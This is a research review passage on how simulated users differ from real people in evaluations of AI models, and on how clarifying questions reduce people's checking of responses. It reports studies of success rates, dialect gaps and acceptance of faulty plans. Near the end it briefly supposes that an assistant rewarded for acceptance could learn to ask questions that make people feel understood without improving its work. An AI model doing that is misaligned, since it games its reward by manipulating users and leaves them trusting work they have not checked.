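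Models also rated the conversations more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall performance, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. This matters for projects such as ALOE, in which one model both plays the user and scores the responses.

The automatic check wasn't a good substitute for people's opinions either. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those marked as successes. Some of these disagreements may come from known errors in the benchmark.

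### Speakers whom simulated users represent poorly

An average over all users can hide larger errors for some groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of tau-bench's shopping tasks. GPT-4o was the agent, and it also played the simulated users.

The researchers ran each task five times with simulated users, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but there were larger differences in both directions among tasks grouped by simulated success rate. The agent succeeded with these participants 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. In the other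 countries, success rates on the easiest tasks were also consistently lower with people than with simulated users.

Part of this pattern could be due to chance. A task with a 15% success rate will fail five times in a row 44% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have gone better in another set of simulated runs too. Luck would also make some of the easiest tasks look easier than they are.

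The comparison between groups is less exposed to this problem, because they all did tasks from the same set. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, with the gap from simulation averaged over the six levels of difficulty:

| Group | Average gap from simulation, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
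| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Simulated users were the worst proxies for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries, but it did differ significantly between speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with African American Vernacular English speakers. For those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences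 between the groups.

Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than those with real users. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. Real users usually caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who studied only simulated failures could spend too much time on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it cope with confused users.

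### A comparison with 1,000 real conversations

Both tau-bench studies gave people a task to act out. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead started with about 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, covering 16 subjects, including health, job applications and songwriting. Its framework, realsim, summarises each person's goal and gives the summary to a simulator, which pursues that goal with a chatbot. It then compares the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, such as the feedback users give, the emotions they express and what they reveal about themselves.

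Most of the seven simulators tested wrote far more than real users, made fewer grammatical errors, gave much more positive feedback and included more personal details. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona tailored to the task.

Adding a tailored persona made simulated users' personal disclosures less realistic for all three models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without one. This is a particular problem for research on asking questions, which often relies on detailed personas, because an assistant doesn't need to ask about a user's job or family if the simulated user has already mentioned them.

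UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to people on most measures. It had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, the collection it was trained on. It also had weaknesses. For example, people expressed sadness more often when writing songs than when choosing brand names, and UserLM did not reproduce the size of that difference.

### Users who don't know, change their minds or leave

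Simulated users in elicitation research usually have an even easier task than the customers in tau-bench. In CAPE's tests, for instance, Bose and colleagues gave the simulated user a written persona and a list of preferences. They prompted it to answer directly if a question matched a listed preference and not to make up others.

Real people often have no such list of preferences. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

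Saracay and colleagues argue that a simulated user who can answer anything rewards an assistant for asking as many questions as possible. They built a shopping benchmark, CoShop, whose simulated users can form some preferences only after the assistant shows them products or explains a feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start. After five turns with these users, the right item was chosen only 27.6% of the time. Unlike real people, CoShop's users never forget or revise a preference. *AcCoRD* (2026) simulates users who are willing to compromise but reveal this only when the assistant has trouble finding what they first asked for.

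Real users also contradict themselves. In the study of interview-based agents, people repeated only about 81% of their survey answers two weeks later. A simulated user with a fixed list is unlikely to change its answers, so a system trained on it has few chances to learn to tell whether a new answer is a correction, a slip or a real change of mind.

How users react to disagreement also matters, because an assistant may question a stated preference before acting on it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies at the same points in 1,777 WildChat conversations. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after the assistant challenged their position and 8.2% of the time after it agreed with them. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

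Luna's reaction depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, which was supposed to be playing that user, argued against it. GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models responded to disagreement more like people did, so the problem varies between simulators. Language models judged which replies counted as pushback and which positions were correct.

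Finally, real users can stop answering. In the photograph study by Pranav M R and colleagues, people typically answered three questions per picture, averaging 2.81 with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have conveyed enough. Their "impatient" simulated users stopped at random points regardless of how good the questions were, which may be why training with them didn't help.

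### How this affects the research on asking questions

Results about how many questions to ask are the most doubtful. Suppose a question would improve the result by 0.07 if the user answered it, and the patience the user loses by being asked counts for 0.05 against that. With a simulated user who always answers, the question is worth 0.02. If only 60% of real users could give a useful answer, it would be worth 0.6 × 0.07 − 0.05 = −0.008, so the assistant shouldn't ask. A question that would improve the result by 0.30 would still be worth 0.13. Simulated users therefore make minor questions seem worth asking when they aren't, but the most important questions usually remain worth asking with real users.

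Comparisons between kinds of question are also less certain, because a simulated user can answer an open question as easily as a yes-or-no question, while a person may find the open question much harder. Small advantages, such as the few points that CAPE's questions added to an average profile, could disappear with real users. Claims about the share of a person's preferences that a system recovers might not hold either.

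Other findings don't depend on simulated users. Logs of real conversations show that assistants rarely ask for clarification, and GATE and OPEN questioned real people. CollabLLM and the model from Pranav M R and colleagues were trained with simulated users but did better with real users than the same models without that training, so useful behavior can carry over. The calculations behind information gain and value of information also hold if the estimates put into them are realistic.

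Poor results with a cooperative simulated user are probably a bad sign for real conversations, but participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study sometimes completed tasks that had failed in every simulated run.

### Making simulated users more realistic

Researchers can still use simulators, and they can compare them with people, choose better ones and improve them. The simplest way to improve a simulator is to rewrite its prompt, but the results have been mixed. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On a set of 50 tasks, the model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, compared with 6% for people. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues limited politeness, their simulated users became better proxies for Indian and Kenyan participants but worse ones for Nigerians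 and speakers of Standard American English.

Training simulators on human messages is more promising. In the study by Suh and colleagues, people preferred the assistant trained with such a simulator. The study also tested each assistant on simulators it hadn't trained with. The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model gained 20 points in conversations with that model, but only 12 with the simulator built from human messages. The assistant trained with that more realistic simulator did best with every simulator tested. Switching simulators is therefore an easy way to detect an assistant that has adapted too closely to one of them.

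In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's accounts of why they had sent each message. They also trained it to show 13 difficult behaviours, including changing its requirements and not cooperating with clarifying questions. On tau-bench, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when three leading general-purpose models played the user, compared with a reported 63.6% with people. With every purpose-built simulator, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with a GPT-5.2 agent. If the human figure comes from their study, part of the gap may reflect the newer agent's ability rather than unrealistic simulated users.

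Agents trained with MIMESIS also outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 in tests with nine other simulated users, but these tests didn't include real people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to rate the assistant as well as reply to it, and their ratings match human ratings more closely than prompted simulators' ratings do.

In research on preferences, a simulated user with a hidden persona has to write like a person and also keep to that persona's wishes. UserLM was the most realistic simulator in realsim's open-ended conversations, but its USI was only 62.0 on tau-bench, where it also had to follow detailed instructions.

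Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare systems broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. For systems that ask about preferences, those people should have a real need of their own, because someone working from an instruction sheet can look up an answer that a real customer might not have.

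## Clarifying questions and how closely people check the answer

Several commercial assistants now ask users clarifying questions before starting a task. Most research on these questions measures whether they improve the response. But answering them can also affect how carefully people check the response, which matters because an assistant can learn what someone wants and still make a mistake.

### Assistants that ask before acting

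ChatGPT's deep research feature searches many sources and writes a long report, which can take tens of minutes, so a misunderstanding at the start wastes a lot of time. OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers describes three steps:

1. An intermediate model asks the user for missing context, such as goals, preferences or constraints.
2. A model combines the request and the user's answers into a more detailed prompt.
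3. The research model works from that prompt.

The research model does not ask clarifying questions. Developers who use it outside ChatGPT have to add the first two steps themselves, or it starts work on the prompt as given. OpenAI's sample instructions for the second step say to treat missing details as open rather than invent them.

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* says users can also edit a proposed plan before the research begins. This lets them correct a wrong guess even if the model didn't ask about it.

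Claude has a tool for asking users questions while it works. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude can ask one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options, and work pauses until the user responds. The questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. Developers can add a box where users can type their own answer. Without one, users whose preference isn't listed have to choose the nearest option.

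Subagents, the helpers Claude starts to handle part of a task, can't use this tool, so a subagent that finds a gap in the request can't ask the user a multiple-choice question itself.

### How often coding agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it.

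Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), so a well-timed question might have prevented some of these interruptions. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

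*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a public data set of almost 18,000 sessions, collected from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

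Baumann and colleagues were surprised that Claude asked clarifying questions much less often in their data than in Anthropic's. The developers who shared their logs may differ from other users, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. A correction also doesn't always mean that the agent should have asked a question, since it can understand a request and still write code that doesn't work.

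### How many questions people will answer

Agents could ask more questions if people were willing to answer them. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested this willingness with a product search. Each participant read about an Amazon product, which then disappeared from the screen, and helped the system find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about its features. The system chose questions that would split the likely products as evenly as possible. After each answer, it showed pictures of the 16 products it ranked highest, and participants could stop whenever they liked.

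In one version, the system received the correct answer to every question, whatever the participant said. In the other, it relied on the participant's own answers:

| | Correct answers supplied | Participants' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, mean | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
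| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Answers that were wrong | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The second version is more realistic, because a real assistant has only the user's answers. Wrong answers misled the system, so it needed more questions to find the product. At an error rate of 12.2%, ten answers would include at least one mistake about 73% of the time, if mistakes were independent. An assistant that asks many questions therefore needs a way to recover from a wrong answer.

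These averages probably overstate most users' patience. The participants were paid workers looking for a particular product, and they usually needed only about five seconds to answer a question. In the photograph study by Pranav M R and colleagues, where questions often called for more than a yes or no, people typically stopped after about three questions.

People may accept a longer exchange when the subject matters to them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies run at Google with people who had their own health questions. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that spent at least four turns asking questions over one that answered immediately. Some said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

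How an assistant presents its questions also affects whether people answer them. In the second study, the assistant placed questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten people responded to them directly. The others often didn't notice the questions or thought they were optional. One participant took them for rhetorical questions to think about.

For the last study, Sayres and colleagues built an assistant that showed its questions in the main column and its best answer so far beside them, so people didn't have to wait for information. They asked 130 people to try both this assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. People were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions, and found it more helpful and better suited to their situation. But they had no clear preference about which to use for a future question. The two assistants also differed in layout, so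 it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the questions.

Most people therefore seem to find a few good questions acceptable. Similarly, GATE's participants generally found an interview no harder than writing a prompt. Systems such as REVOIR subtract a penalty for the time and patience a question takes, but not for mistakes that users might miss because the assistant asked a question.

### Two questions or none

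*Is That Clear?*, a 2026 experiment, tested whether people check a response less carefully after answering questions. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, buying a smart lock, buying a car, finding an apartment, planning a trip to New York, and arranging a group dinner.

Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference left open. For example, someone buying the smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could install it themselves or pay someone else to.

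Half of the participants received a response immediately. The other half first answered two questions, each about a preference left open in one part of the decision, and the response followed their choices. The program chose their preference for the third part at random. For participants who weren't asked any questions, it chose all three preferences at random.

The researchers prepared the responses in advance, with one paragraph for each part and about 200 words in all. Each participant saw one correct response and two that each broke one requirement. In the group that answered questions, one fault was in a part that the questions had covered and the other was in the one part they had not.

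A faulty paragraph still followed the person's preference. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves might read a plan for doing so in which a bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The list of requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by checking the plan against it. Each of the 18 faults appeared equally often in covered and uncovered parts, so differences between the faults can't explain differences between the two kinds of part.

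The researchers had also considered using factual errors, which people could find only by checking a source. But in a pilot with 21 people, only one found the factual error, compared with six who found the broken requirement. The main experiment therefore used broken requirements.

### What changed after the questions

After reading each response, participants either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request, or chose to use the response as it was. These are the main differences between the groups:

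| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faults named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
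| Responses for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them, but their general trust in it did not differ significantly from the other group's. They seem to have become more comfortable with these particular responses without finding the assistant more reliable.

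The differences in naming and noticing faults point towards less careful checking, but they could be due to chance. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the two positions of the fault:

| Faulty responses | No questions | Fault in a part the questions covered | Fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Faulty paragraph not marked for changes | 57% | 72% | 59% |
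| Fault named in a written request | 38% | 23% | 37% |

On all three measures, people who had answered questions did significantly worse than those who hadn't when the fault was in a part the questions had covered. When the fault was elsewhere, the two groups had similar results. Those who had answered questions apparently treated the parts they had discussed as settled, but they don't seem to have become careless about the whole response, even though they spent less time on it.

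### Questions and tailoring together

Participants who had answered questions accepted both correct and faulty responses more often, which isn't necessarily a mistake. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and faulty responses was about the same in both groups, at 24 percentage points after questions and 22 without them. On this measure, people who had answered questions were no worse at telling good responses from bad ones.

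Part of that willingness was reasonable, because the responses suited them better. Requests to change something as a matter of taste fell from 19% of responses to 11%. Someone who wanted a professional to install the lock had a good reason to reject a plan to install it themselves, even if that plan met every requirement.

The shorter review time is also ambiguous. People who were asked questions had already considered two of their preferences while answering, whereas the others had to consider theirs while reading the response. The review time didn't include the time spent answering, so people may have spent some of the 26 seconds on the questions instead.

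A more fundamental problem is that the experiment tested questions and tailoring together. Answering a question may make people feel that the assistant has understood them and dealt with the matter, but seeing their choice in the response may have the same effect, even if nobody asked them about it. The parts of the response that the questions covered were also the parts that followed people's stated preferences, so under either explanation, people would miss more faults there.

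The researchers suspect that both the questions and the tailoring contributed. They argue that tailoring alone may not explain why people felt less need to double-check the response as a whole, although a plan that fits well could also make checking seem less necessary. A further experiment could separate the two by tailoring some responses to preferences people gave in an earlier survey, without asking questions in the conversation.

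Repeating the experiment with decisions that affect the participants would also be useful. The participants in this experiment weren't going to live in the apartment or spend their own money on the lock, so they may have checked less than they would at home. On the other hand, the instructions told them to compare each response with the requirements, and everyday assistants seldom tell users to do that.

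### Why acceptance is weak evidence of understanding

Developers may be tempted to treat an accepted response as a sign that the assistant understood the user. Suppose an assistant breaks a requirement in 20 of every 100 responses, and people accept its responses at the rates in the experiment:

| Out of 100 responses | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 80 × 0.61 = 48.8 | 80 × 0.76 = 60.8 |
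| Faulty and accepted | 20 × 0.39 = 7.8 | 20 × 0.52 = 10.4 |
| Total accepted | 56.6 | 71.2 |
| Share of accepted responses that are faulty | 14% | 15% |

Asking questions raises the acceptance rate from about 57% to 71%, but an accepted response is no more likely to meet the user's requirements than before. People also use about a third more faulty responses.

People may also accept a faulty paragraph for different reasons. At the end of the experiment, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants if they had noticed it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unmarked 92% of the time when they said they hadn't noticed the fault, 90% when they said they had only suspected a problem, and 24% when they said they had noticed it. Some in this last group may have thought the fault was unimportant or not worth a request, while others may have remembered noticing it only after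 hearing the explanation.

Someone may accept the lock plan without noticing the two-week delay, so accepting it doesn't show that the wait suits them. A preference model trained on that choice could learn to treat the deadline as unimportant. In principle, an assistant rewarded for acceptance could also learn to ask questions that make people feel understood, whether or not the answers improve its work.

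The experiment didn't include responses that contradicted what people had just told the assistant. People might notice that kind of mistake more easily because they would remember the choice they had just made. So when someone accepts a response, that may be better evidence that the assistant followed their stated choice than that it met all their other needs.

Coding agents raise a similar problem. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote virtually everything they committed (saved to the project), and 55.9% when they shared the writing. The researchers caution that users may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less. Keeping more of the code didn't mean that it was safer. An automated scan found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually everything and 0.15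 when the work was shared, though different kinds of project could explain part of that gap.

*Is That Clear?* suggests that an assistant run extra checks on the parts of a response that its questions covered, and show users which requirements it has checked and which details it has assumed. The assistant could also ask users to compare the finished plan with their requirements. The paper doesn't test these remedies, and another question would take more of the user's time. But the answer to "The bracket takes two weeks to arrive. Is that all right?" would reveal more about what the user wants than a click to accept the whole plan.
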